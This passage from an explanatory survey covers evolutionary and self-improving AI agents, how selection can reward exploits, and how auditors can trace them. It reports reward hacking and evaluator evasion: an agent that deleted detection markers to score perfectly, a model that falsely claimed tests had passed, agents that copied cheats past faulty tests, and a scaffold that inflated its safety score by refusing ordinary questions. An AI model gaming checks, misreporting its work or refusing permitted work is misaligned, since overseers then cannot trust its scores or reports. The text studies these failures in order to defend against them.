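Published cases probably also overrepresent exploits with spectacular scores. Researchers are likely to investigate a kernel that appears to run 100 times faster, but they may never check one that gains 5% by skipping a small part of the calculation. Researchers also fix many exploits before they publish. Bérczi ran about ten experiments on each problem, partly to close loopholes. A paper that reports only the final run would omit such loopholes.

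Studies can count the attempts that use an exploit, to measure how far it spreads, or the runs that contain one, to measure how often a search finds one. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) found that once an agent exploits the evaluation, its later attempts tend to inherit the exploit. If an agent finds a loophole on its tenth attempt out of 40 and keeps using it, 31 attempts count as exploits, but the agent discovered only one. The study therefore labels original and inherited exploits separately.

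The few available exploit rates come from particular setups and may not carry over to other models or tasks. For example, AdaEvolve skipped nearly all the database transactions in two of 40 runs. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) notes that exploit rates in tests of tool-using agents vary with the task and the model's training method.

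## Agents that rewrite themselves and pass on their changes

Unlike an evolved prompt or GPU kernel, which only does its task, a self-improving agent also writes the next edit. One change can therefore affect both how well the agent works and how it alters its descendants. Such agents have made large gains on coding benchmarks. One also earned a perfect score by removing the evidence its evaluator checked for.

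### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system evolves coding agents, each consisting of Python code around a language model whose weights never change. The first agent has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each of the 80 iterations goes through five steps:

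1. The program picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few children.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's log from a task it failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts a small set of coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts a larger set.
5. The archive stores every child that can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

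If an agent solves a fraction $\alpha$ of its tasks and has $n$ working children, its chance of becoming the next parent is proportional to

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}.$$

An agent that solves half its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. A childless agent that solves 30% gets 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent.

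On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the best evolved agent solved 50% of the tasks, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the tasks used to select agents during the search, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Nearly a third of the gain on the selection tasks therefore did not carry over to the full benchmark. The useful changes included a tool for editing part of a file instead of overwriting the whole file, and a routine that makes several attempts and has another model choose the best.

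Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran three restricted versions. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by the best agent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The version without an archive hardly improved, but it lacked both a variety of parents and a way to undo a bad edit, so its low score overstates what diversity contributes. The greedy version could always return to its best agent, so its gap to the full system, about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot, is a better estimate. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gap there is probably not just luck. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent also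 scored lower than their parents, and a greedy search would have abandoned them.

The instructions given to o1 for SWE-bench included the benchmark's private tests, which could have leaked into an agent's code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues inspected the logs and edits and found no sign of a leak. The transfer results support this finding. The agent evolved on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 59.5% of tasks when it ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19.0% for the first agent. It also solved 28.9% of Polyglot, where leaked SWE-bench tests would not have helped, nearly as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot.

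Transfer in the other direction was weaker. The agent evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. Its lead over the first agent on Polyglot shrank to little more than one point when it ran on either of two Claude models instead of o3-mini, the model used in its evolution.

### A perfect score from missing markers

In a separate experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried to evolve an agent that would not hallucinate tool use. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet's input was very long, it sometimes wrote a command and a made-up result as plain text without running the command. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed, although it had never run them.

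To detect this, the agent's code added special markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. The evaluator searched for those markers in the text the model had written itself, where they would mean that the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. For each task, it could earn up to one point for a log without detected hallucinations and, once it had achieved that, up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average, with a maximum of 2. The researchers instructed the agents not to change the markers and hid the checking functions from them during self-modification.

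Agent 96, one of two agents that stood out after 150 iterations, scored 1.67 without exploiting the detector. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool calls, which made hallucinations easier to spot, and then tried several remedies. One deleted a claimed tool result from the output if no tool had run. This keeps the false report from doing harm, though the model may still write it.

Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes to the original agent. The second change replaced the markers with a differently structured record of each tool call. Without the markers, the detector passed a log as clean whether or not the model had invented its tool calls. A comment in the new code describes the change as "Use structured format instead of text markers", and a reviewer who knew nothing about the detector could easily have approved it as tidying. The edit broke an explicit instruction.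 The published record doesn't settle whether the model was trying to evade the detector or only reorganizing the log, though the score would have been the same either way.

Hiding the checking functions didn't prevent the exploit because the agents could still edit the code that wrote the markers. Hiding the functions may have made exploits rarer. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that hacking was more frequent when the agents could see them, but gave no counts.

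The archive records each agent's parent and the code changes between them, so the researchers could trace the perfect score to the edit that removed the markers. Comparing parent and child shows the deleted lines. The edit would have been harder to find in the finished program, where a reader would have to notice that the markers were missing. But someone still had to read the record. The evaluator ranked agent 114 above agent 96, so an unattended run would have returned 114 as its best result.

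### Selecting for safety as well as capability

*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) makes safety part of the fitness. Its candidates are scaffolds that coordinate several calls to a language model, for example by having copies of the model debate an answer. The search starts with seven hand-designed scaffolds and groups similar ones together. Within each group, it uses capability and safety scores the way GEPA uses task scores, dropping a scaffold only if another scores at least as well on both and better on one. A language model then mutates or combines the survivors to make ten new scaffolds per generation.

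The safety score is the share of responses to harmful requests that a judge model rates as safe. Rosser and Foerster ran the search for 20 generations on each of three capability benchmarks. They also measured helpfulness on ordinary questions, but the search did not use this measure for selection. The table gives percentages, with ranges for the seven hand-designed scaffolds.

| Benchmark | Scaffold | Capability | Safety | Helpfulness |
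|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | hand-designed | 61.4–78.0 | 18.0–40.8 | 85.2–87.2 |
| | evolved, best overall | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | hand-designed | 77.6–81.6 | 18.0–40.8 | 85.2–87.2 |
| | evolved, best overall | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | hand-designed | 28.4–32.4 | 18.0–40.8 | 85.2–87.2 |
| | evolved, best overall | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |
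| | evolved, highest safety | 31.2 | 95.2 | 49.6 |

Rosser and Foerster report an average safety gain of 79.4% and a maximum of 110.7%. These figures match the relative gains over the safest hand-designed scaffold, which were about 111%, 107% and 21% in the three runs, so the average is not close to any of them. They also state in the abstract that capability held steady or improved, which is true for MMLU and GPQA but not for DROP, where the evolved scaffold scored lower than six of the seven hand-designed ones.

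The scaffold with 95.2% safety reached that score trivially, by refusing questions outside its domain with a stock apology. Rosser and Foerster noticed because its helpfulness was 43% lower, and they excluded it when choosing the best scaffold. The best MMLU scaffold also lost about ten points of helpfulness, so needless refusals may account for some of its safety gain too.

Rosser and Foerster also ran the search with the safety score reversed, so that harmful responses raised a scaffold's fitness. They never instructed the editing model to produce unsafe designs. After ten generations, the most harmful scaffold gave unsafe responses 81.6% of the time. They conclude that unsafe scaffolds are easier to find than safe ones, but the evidence is weak. A hand-designed scaffold that only asks the model to reason step by step had already reached 76.8%, and the margin of error on each figure is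 4.8 points. When they selected for capability alone, safety changed little.

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) proposes a related safeguard, requiring an agent that edits itself to pass safety tests before it can make the next edit. An agent that refuses everything could pass a badly chosen set of tests, as the GPQA scaffold nearly did.

### Agents that edit how they improve

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents can't change the step that proposes improvements. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts that step into the agent's own editable code. Some agents then added a performance log and a memory of what earlier changes had achieved. The system's score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, roughly the same gain as the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

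Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also repeated the archive comparison on two tasks outside ordinary programming, with five runs per version. One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper. The other was to write reward functions for training a simulated robot. The median test scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
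| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Fixed procedure for making edits | 0.0 | 0.213 |

The archive's advantage was statistically significant on both tasks, but the difference on paper decisions is smaller than it looks. Some of the archive's benefit there was in helping the search find the right answer format. The first agent scored zero because it didn't use the required format, and random guesses in that format would score about 0.5.

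The ability to make improvements also transferred. Starting from agents evolved on those two tasks, the system took 50 iterations to produce a grader of olympiad mathematics that scored 0.63, while the original editing procedure produced a median of 0.0. That low score was again partly due to formatting. Still, the result suggests that an inherited change to the editing procedure can affect work very different from the tasks on which it was selected, and the same might be true of a harmful change.

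Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report that, for safety, they ran all agents in sandboxes, kept the test tasks hidden and released the complete logs. They note that hidden tests don't stop agents from gaming the training score, and warn that self-improving systems could change faster than people can audit them. In the main experiments, agents could not change how parents were selected or how agents were evaluated, although the researchers also tried letting them modify parent selection.

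*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes another self-editing system and two of its risks. The agent may delete safety restrictions from its own scaffold, or it may bypass a task during evaluation and obtain the answer directly. The system therefore keeps all its safeguards in parts that the agent can't modify.

### How a lineage keeps an exploit

Inheriting an exploit is a separate risk from discovering one. A search may need thousands of attempts to find an exploit, but once an agent has it, its children start with its code and keep the exploit unless a later edit removes it.

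The Darwin Gödel Machine's selection rule suggests how quickly an exploit could spread. Suppose two agents without children can each solve 30% of their tasks legitimately, but one has an exploit that raises its measured score to 60%. The agent without the exploit has a weight of 0.12 and the other has a weight of 0.73, so the search is about six times as likely to pick the exploiting agent. Once the exploiting agent has five children, its weight also falls to 0.12. But if the children inherit the exploit and its score, each of them starts at 0.73. The exploit can therefore fill any share of the archive, even though the rule limits how often the search returns to one agent.

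A flawed edit can also spread without raising the score if the agent carrying it has a separate, useful change. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for such edits in the released records of several systems. They define harness tampering as a change to the scaffold that violates a requirement on how it runs, measures, records, selects or passes on results, whether or not the change helps the agent. One example is code that saves an accuracy of 1.0 in place of the measured value.

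The language model GPT-5.6 Luna, acting as auditor, flagged tampering in 63.1% of iterations of the Darwin Gödel Machine and 73.6% of iterations of Hyperagents. The final best agents carried an average of 3.5 flagged edits in the Darwin Gödel Machine and 5.2 in Hyperagents. Some of these edits had entered the lineage in the first ten iterations and remained at the end of runs of 80 to 100 iterations.

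These rates are uncertain. In a test with planted edits, the auditor found 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. If a typical iteration contained 15 harmless edits and the auditor's errors were independent, 62% of iterations would have at least one false alarm. Ordinary edits should cause fewer false alarms, because Wang and colleagues placed the harmless test edits at the same locations as the tampering and gave them the same apparent purpose. The best agents could also have accumulated their flagged edits without selection favouring those edits, since any long lineage would collect several at a rate of about one per iteration.

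The audit also does not measure how much of an agent's score came from the flagged edits, so it is compatible with the finding by Zhang, Hu and colleagues that their agents showed no harmful or malicious behaviour. It does provide evidence that questionable edits can survive dozens of rounds of selection. Roesner and Kohno (2026) likewise found in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that contaminated benchmarks can affect later versions of self-modifying agents, and that the effect often persists after further evolution on clean benchmarks.

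### Agents that copy an accepted cheat

Exploits can also spread between agents that read one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents (counted once for each round they took part in). Every programming problem had one test with a wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if a task was impossible. In the team experiments, agents could read a shared file of their teammates' code, usually labeled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it had not.

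When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In the first round, when the shared file was still empty and agents had no cheats to copy, 33% of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a line in the teams' instructions under which any code that passed the visible tests counted as accepted.

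Labelling a cheat as rejected only partly deterred agents from copying it. Most still did, compared with nearly all when the same cheat was labelled "accepted". Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheats went on to cheat.

Vaid's two explanations are that agents may treat an "accepted" label as permission, and that the code itself shows them a method that passes the faulty test. The second would explain why rejection has limited effect, since a rejected cheat still contains the method. In one comparison, removing the labels reduced copying only from 81 of 84 agents to 74.

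Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating most when they came before the cheat was accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82% if it was already marked as accepted in the record. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours, one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. Over three further rounds, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

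Most of the experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and the effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, though this may not hold for other Claude models or other settings. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) also found that reward hacking can pass between coding agents. According to Vaid, Claude Opus 4.7 copied hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 in that paper's tests. Hu and colleagues found that even agents built on small open models could induce hacking in stronger closed ones, and that hacks could survive when a system combined the agents' candidate solutions.

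The 94% figure from Vaid's experiments is not an estimate of how often exploits would spread in evolutionary search. The agents in Vaid's teams had no offspring, and no fitness score decided which of them would continue. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The faulty test was impossible to pass without cheating, whereas an evolving program can often raise its score honestly.

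Cheats can spread through systems such as AlphaEvolve because these systems show a language model high-scoring programs to build on, and an undetected exploit among them looks like accepted work. Selection could then strengthen the effect by removing legitimate programs with lower scores from the examples. In a self-editing agent, the model doesn't need to copy the exploit, because the child inherits the code that contains it.

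How much cheating carries over to new tasks seems to depend on what one agent passes to the next. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Some evolutionary systems pass on only code, while others also pass on logs and memories. To test directly whether this difference matters, researchers could plant the same exploit in several archives, vary whether descendants receive only the code or also the logs and memories, and count how many still use the exploit.

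## Working out what selection rewarded

A trait can spread through an archive because the evaluator rewarded it, because it came with something else that raised the score, because the editing model kept adding it, or by luck. Developers have to separate these causes to find out whether an evolved system is good at its task or only exploits a quirk in its tests.

*Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) explains a distinction that philosophers of biology use to work out what selection rewarded. There is *selection of* a trait if individuals with it do better on average than those without it, and *selection for* the trait if having it causes them to do better. Sober's example is a toy that sorts marbles through round holes. If all the round marbles are red and none of the square ones are, only red marbles fall through. There is then selection of both redness and roundness, but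 selection for roundness only, because a green round marble would also have fallen through.

### The Price equation

George Price's equation, from 1970, splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it from definitions alone. Let candidate $i$ make up a fraction $q_i$ of the population, with fitness $w_i$ and trait value $z_i$. The trait can be anything measurable, such as a prompt's length, or 1 if the prompt contains a certain phrase and 0 if it doesn't. If $\bar w$ is the average fitness, the descendants of candidate $i$ make up a fraction $q_i'=q_iw_i/\bar w$ of the next population. Let $\Delta z_i$ be the difference between their average trait value and that of candidate $i$. Subtracting the old average from the new one gives

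$$\Delta\bar z=\sum_i (q_i'-q_i)\,z_i+\sum_i q_i'\,\Delta z_i=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}.$$

The covariance is the selection term, and it is positive when candidates with more of the trait have higher fitness. The other term, often called the transmission term, covers all differences between parents and offspring, including mutations.

Suppose a judge model scores four prompts. Two lead to sound reasoning, and two use wording that the judge happens to score highly. Each prompt's share of the next generation is proportional to its score.

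| Prompt | Score | Sound reasoning | Favoured wording | Share of next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/8 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3/8 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3/8 |

The average score rises from 2 to 2.5. The covariance between score and wording is 0.5. Dividing this by the initial average score of 2 gives 0.25, so the favoured wording spreads from 50% of prompts to 75%. The covariance between score and reasoning is zero, so sound reasoning stays at 50%. A developer who saw only the higher average score might think the prompts now led to better reasoning.

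So far the copies have been exact. Now suppose the editing model adds reasoning instructions to half of the copies that lack them, regardless of their scores. Sound reasoning then rises from 50% to 75%, just as the wording did, but the cause is editing rather than selection.

Separating the two requires a record of which prompts came from which parents. Frank points out that with this record, one can work backwards from the two populations to calculate the fitness values and the changes in transmission. *Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (2013) proposes using the equation this way to measure how much of an evolutionary algorithm's progress comes from selection and how much from its other operators.

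The equation holds for any two populations linked by descent, whatever caused the change, so critics have dismissed it as a tautology. Frank agrees that it is a mathematical identity but argues that it is valuable because it separates selection from other causes of change. The equation also doesn't contain enough information to predict several generations ahead. For an auditor, the main limitation is that its selection term measures selection *of* a trait, using a covariance between the trait and the score that can be large even if the trait has no effect on the score.

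### Traits that always occur together

Suppose instead that prompts C and D lead to sound reasoning and A and B don't. Reasoning and wording then both have a covariance of 0.5 with the score, and both spread to 75%. No analysis of these four scores can separate the two traits, because no prompt has one without the other.

In *What Darwin Got Wrong*, Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that when two traits occur together, there is no fact about which one natural selection favoured. Selection has no mind to intend one over the other, and they thought no laws could settle the matter. They accepted that experiments can separate causes from correlations elsewhere, for instance by testing whether the whisky or the ice in a drink makes people tipsy. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replies that this concession undoes their argument, because selection for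 a trait is also a causal relation. Hearts both pump blood and make noise, but a biologist can ask how an animal would fare if its heart did only one of these. If two genes always occur together, researchers can disable one, then the other, then both.

Developers can do the same with prompts, at much lower cost. In the example where the traits coincide, they could write the missing combinations, score them with the original judge and also check the answers independently. The results might look like this:

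| Version of the prompt | Judge's score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| wording and reasoning | 3 | 80% |
| wording only | 3 | 50% |
| reasoning only | 1 | 80% |
| neither | 1 | 50% |

The judge's score depends only on the wording, so selection rewarded the wording. The reasoning spread because it happened to occur in the same prompts, which biologists call hitchhiking. Deleting a real improvement and deleting an exploit both lower the judge's score, so the score can identify the rewarded trait, but the independent check is needed to tell whether that trait is an improvement or an exploit.

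Testing the version with neither trait also matters, because one trait can substitute for the other. If the judge gives 3 points for containing at least one of two phrases, a prompt with both keeps its score when a developer deletes only one. The developer has to delete both to see that the phrases affected the score.

### Drift in a model's weights

Evolution strategies (ES) are an extreme example of change that nobody selected for. The ES update to each weight is the learning rate times the covariance between the noise added to that weight and the standardized reward. With 30 perturbed models, the noise added to a weight that has no effect on the reward will still correlate with the reward by chance, typically by about 0.18 in one direction or the other, and the update will move the weight in that direction.

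*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) uses the Price equation to describe natural selection and gradient-based training in one framework. It splits each update into a part that follows the slope of performance, a part for biases such as momentum, and random noise that averages zero. The noise can still move a model a long way, because random steps rarely cancel out completely.

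Hoy and colleagues calculated how far. If the reward doesn't depend on a weight, each ES update changes that weight by a random amount with variance $\alpha^2/N$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $N$ the number of perturbed models. Over $d$ such weights and $T$ updates, the expected squared length of the total change is

$$\frac{\alpha^2 dT}{N}.$$

They trained Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion weights, on four tasks in turn, with 100 ES updates per task, $\alpha=0.00075$ and $N=30$. For the first task, the formula predicts a length of $\sqrt{0.00075^2\times 4\times10^9\times100/30}$, or about 87. The table compares the predictions with the measured distances from the original model.

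| After training on | ES, predicted | ES, measured | GRPO, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 86.6 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| Math | 122.5 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| Chemistry | 150.0 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 173.2 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

Rounding the number of weights to 4 billion makes the match look slightly better than it is. Hoy and colleagues' own fit implies that the model moved as if 96.4% of its weights were irrelevant to the reward. For a Llama model, the figure was 102.4%, meaning it moved a little further than a pure random walk would.

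The formula has no term for the task, and the weights would have moved almost as far if the scores had been random numbers. Even so, training on Countdown alone raised the model's accuracy from 20.5% to 75.1% with 100 ES updates, and to 74.5% with GRPO.

Very little of the model's movement is learning. For a reward with a constant slope, Hoy and colleagues derive the share of an update's squared length that lies along that slope. With these settings, that share is at most about 32 parts in 4 billion. The useful parts of successive updates point the same way and add up, but over 100 updates they would still move the model only about 0.075 in the useful direction, compared with 87 in total.

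Comparing the weights before and after ES training reveals little about what the evaluator rewarded, because the largest changes are mostly noise. To find the changes that mattered, Ba and colleagues had to undo the others and measure accuracy again.

As in Abdi and colleagues' runs, ES changed nearly all the weights and GRPO only a small share. The two methods' changes were also nearly at right angles. Hoy and colleagues could still mix the two final models in several proportions without a sharp drop in accuracy on any of the four tasks, and most of the difference between the models was unrelated to the rewards.

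Drift that doesn't affect the reward can affect other behaviour. After each stage of training, Hoy and colleagues measured how far the model's outputs had moved, in KL divergence, on the task just trained and on the other three. The average movement on the other tasks was 0.53 times the movement on the trained task for ES and 0.23 times for GRPO. Each method had only three random seeds, and the standard deviations were 0.41 and 0.11, so the size of this difference is very uncertain. Training on math moved the ES model's chemistry answers by 0.27 nats with one seed and 1.28 with another. Training on chemistry usually moved the GRPO model's BoolQ answers by about 0.04 nats, but by 4.4 with one seed.

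On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the ES model's score fell from 77.5% to 73.8% over the four tasks, while the GRPO model's rose to 78.3%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions precisely, the ES model's score rose from 79.7% to 81.9%, while the GRPO model's fell to 78.4%. Neither test was part of the reward, so it would be wrong to conclude from comparing the ES model with the original that training rewarded following instructions or penalized general knowledge.

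### A circuit that nobody could fully explain

Small systems can also be hard to interpret. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit evolved to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that configured 100 cells in one corner of a reprogrammable chip. The evaluator played ten half-second tones to the physical chip and rewarded a large difference between the average output voltages for the two frequencies. The chip had no clock to time the tones, and each cell responded in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the cycles the circuit had to tell apart.

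The search used a population of 50 and ran for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks. The final circuit appeared to work perfectly. Its output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts when the tone changed.

Thompson tried to find out which cells mattered. Tracing the connections ruled out about half of them. A program then fixed cells at constant values one after another, keeping each change only if the circuit's performance did not drop. This left 32 cells. Some had no connected path to the output, but fixing them still worsened the circuit's performance, in one case severely. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

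This procedure also showed that testing parts one at a time can miss small effects. A few cells contributed so little that fixing any one of them made no detectable difference, but performance dropped noticeably once the program had fixed them all. Thompson had to check these cells by hand, watching the output for minutes at a time.

Further work explained only part of how the circuit worked. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced its behaviour, and the physical effect behind its timing remained a guess. In the evolutionary record, the first ancestor that responded to frequency had the same logic diagram as its immediate predecessor, which did not respond, so the crucial change was in the physical details of the chip.

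Finding out what selection had rewarded was easier. The circuit worked throughout the 10-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but its output became unsteady when the chip was hotter or colder. When Thompson moved it to a different part of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7%. Selection had favoured distinguishing the tones on one patch of silicon at the temperatures of one laboratory. Every test took place under those conditions, so a circuit could not score higher by also working under others.

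As a remedy, Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages. There was reason to expect this to help, because another member of the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new location, and 100 more generations there restored perfect performance.

### Reading weights, prompts, code and lineages

The kind of candidate determines how much a reader can learn before running any tests.

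| Record | What a reader can see | What reading alone can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | where and how far the model moved | which changes raised the reward |
| Prompts | every instruction | how the model will respond to each one |
| Code | the operations the program carries out | which of them explain the score |
| Lineages | when a trait appeared and what scores followed | whether the trait caused those scores |

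Code is precise, but a run may produce too much of it to review. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes how 11 mathematicians followed their AlphaEvolve runs, which could each produce tens of thousands of programs. Programs of more than 1,000 lines took too long to review, so the mathematicians relied mainly on the score chart, the mathematical objects that the programs produced and pictures of those objects. One user couldn't tell whether a good result was "just a lucky configuration" or a new strategy. Some let a run continue to see whether simpler solutions would appear. The interface's tree of ancestors and descendants also helped users notice branches that kept producing good ideas.

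Researchers can use a lineage to find the edit to examine, as they did for the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed its detector's markers. But a record of edits and scores leaves out the rule for choosing which candidates to keep. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) argues that lineages should include these selection decisions, because changing a threshold can change which model a company releases without any change to training. Suppose agent A scores 80 on capability with five safety failures, and agent B scores 78 with two. A wins if the limit is five failures, but lowering the limit to four rules A out, so B wins. Someone who sees only the edits and capability scores can't work out why B replaced A.

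Influence is also harder to trace when agents pass on memories. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), part of the lineage is lost when an agent summarizes what it has learned or stores it in a form that people can't read. For example, if an agent reads ten old logs and writes a one-line rule, a bad log can affect a later agent that never receives any of the log's text. The survey concludes that an incomplete record can support only a partial claim, so the lack of a visible link doesn't prove that there was no influence.

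### Removal, replay and a changed evaluator

Removing a trait and rescoring the candidate is usually the easiest experiment. It measures what the trait contributes now, which may differ from what it contributed when it spread. Suppose an agent evolves a routine that repeats failed commands, and this raises its score because one of its tools is unreliable. If a later edit repairs the tool, removing the routine no longer affects the score, although selection once favoured it. To test the routine's original effect, developers would have to remove it from the ancestor in which it first appeared.

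Replaying a lineage can help separate selection from luck. Researchers return to the population in which a trait first appeared and run the search from there many times. If neither the trait nor anything linked to it affects selection, each candidate in a population of 100 is equally likely to become the ancestor of all later candidates, so a trait that starts in one candidate would take over in about 1% of runs. If it takes over in 10 out of 20 replays, luck is a very poor explanation. For a direct comparison, researchers can also run replays in which the program shuffles the scores among the candidates. If the trait spreads just as often in those replays, its success wasn't due to the evaluator.

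Even a trait that spreads reliably in replays may do so only because selection favors something else in the same candidate. Researchers therefore need to run replays from two versions of the ancestor, one with the trait and one without it. Running twenty replays of one of Bérczi's typical AlphaEvolve runs, one after another, would take roughly two to three weeks. If the provider has since replaced the language model that writes the edits, the replays also test a different source of mutations.

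Exact reconstruction is easier with ES. The seeds and rewards determine every update, so 100 updates with 30 perturbed models each require only 6,000 stored numbers, plus the original weights and the settings. An auditor could rebuild all 3,000 perturbed models, subject to small rounding differences between machines, and measure an understandable trait in each, such as answer length. The covariance between length and reward would then show whether the updates had favoured longer answers. The auditor wouldn't need to interpret individual weights, but would have to think of the trait first, and a positive covariance could come from something else that accompanies length.

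Developers can test why a trait raised the score by changing the evaluator. If they suspect that a judge gives certain wording higher scores, they can remove that wording from the answers before the judge scores them, and rescore the archive. If the leading candidates lose their advantage, the judge's response to the wording explains their lead. In Wahi's keyword case, the independent measure of precision provided a similar test.

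Rescoring an archive shows how a different evaluator would rank the existing candidates, but finding out what would have evolved under that evaluator requires a new search. As with reward ensembles, a new evaluator that shares the old one's errors will still rank the same candidates highest.

### Predicting open-ended search

All of these methods explain a search after it has happened, but some searches may be hard to predict or control in advance. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) discuss open-ended search, which aims to keep producing new things instead of converging on one solution. It might design neural networks, learning algorithms or, most ambitiously, general AI. They argue that it raises its own safety problem, because people may not be able to predictably control a system whose purpose is to be creative.

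*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that an open-ended system has no fixed, explicit objective, so developers can't check its behaviour against one. Its aims and behaviour may change as it runs, and guidance that worked early on may stop working. Small changes can also cascade through interacting agents and tools, which makes outcomes hard to reproduce or trace to a cause.

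The usual reply is that open-ended search may be hard to predict, but it is easier to audit than gradient training. Evolutionary systems can keep a full record of their candidates, so on this view a reader can trace a suspicious trait back to one edit in one parent. Gradient training leaves no comparable edit to read, because it spreads the effect of each batch of data over many weights.

Much of this advantage comes from having candidates that people can read, which evolution doesn't guarantee. ES updates, for example, are harder to interpret than GRPO's because they alter nearly every weight. Gradient training can also keep useful records. If a GRPO run saves its sampled answers and their scores, an auditor can calculate whether longer or more confident answers earned more reward, without rebuilding any models.

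A complete and readable lineage may still not contain the cause of a high score. Some GenProg programs got perfect scores because another candidate had deleted the test files, so their own ancestry would show no edit that touched those files. To find the cause, an auditor would need a record of the evaluator's state as well as the candidate's history.

Auditing also can't replace prediction if a system acts in the world while it evolves. Developers might use a lineage to identify the edit that led an agent to delete a customer's data, but only after the data was gone. A good record is much more useful for experiments in a sandbox, where developers can discard a bad agent before anyone uses it. In an open-ended search, the record has to include the selection rule used at every step, since a trait may have spread under a rule that the system later dropped.

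## Protecting the evaluator

Developers can use a lineage to trace how an exploit spread, but by then the search has already used much of its budget on it. They can also make the evaluator harder to exploit by locking the scoring code, hiding some tests, saving a fresh test for the winner, disqualifying candidates that break a rule and inspecting the results themselves. Each of these defences has known gaps. Some newer methods change the evaluator during training, as the model learns to satisfy it.

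### Locking the scoring code

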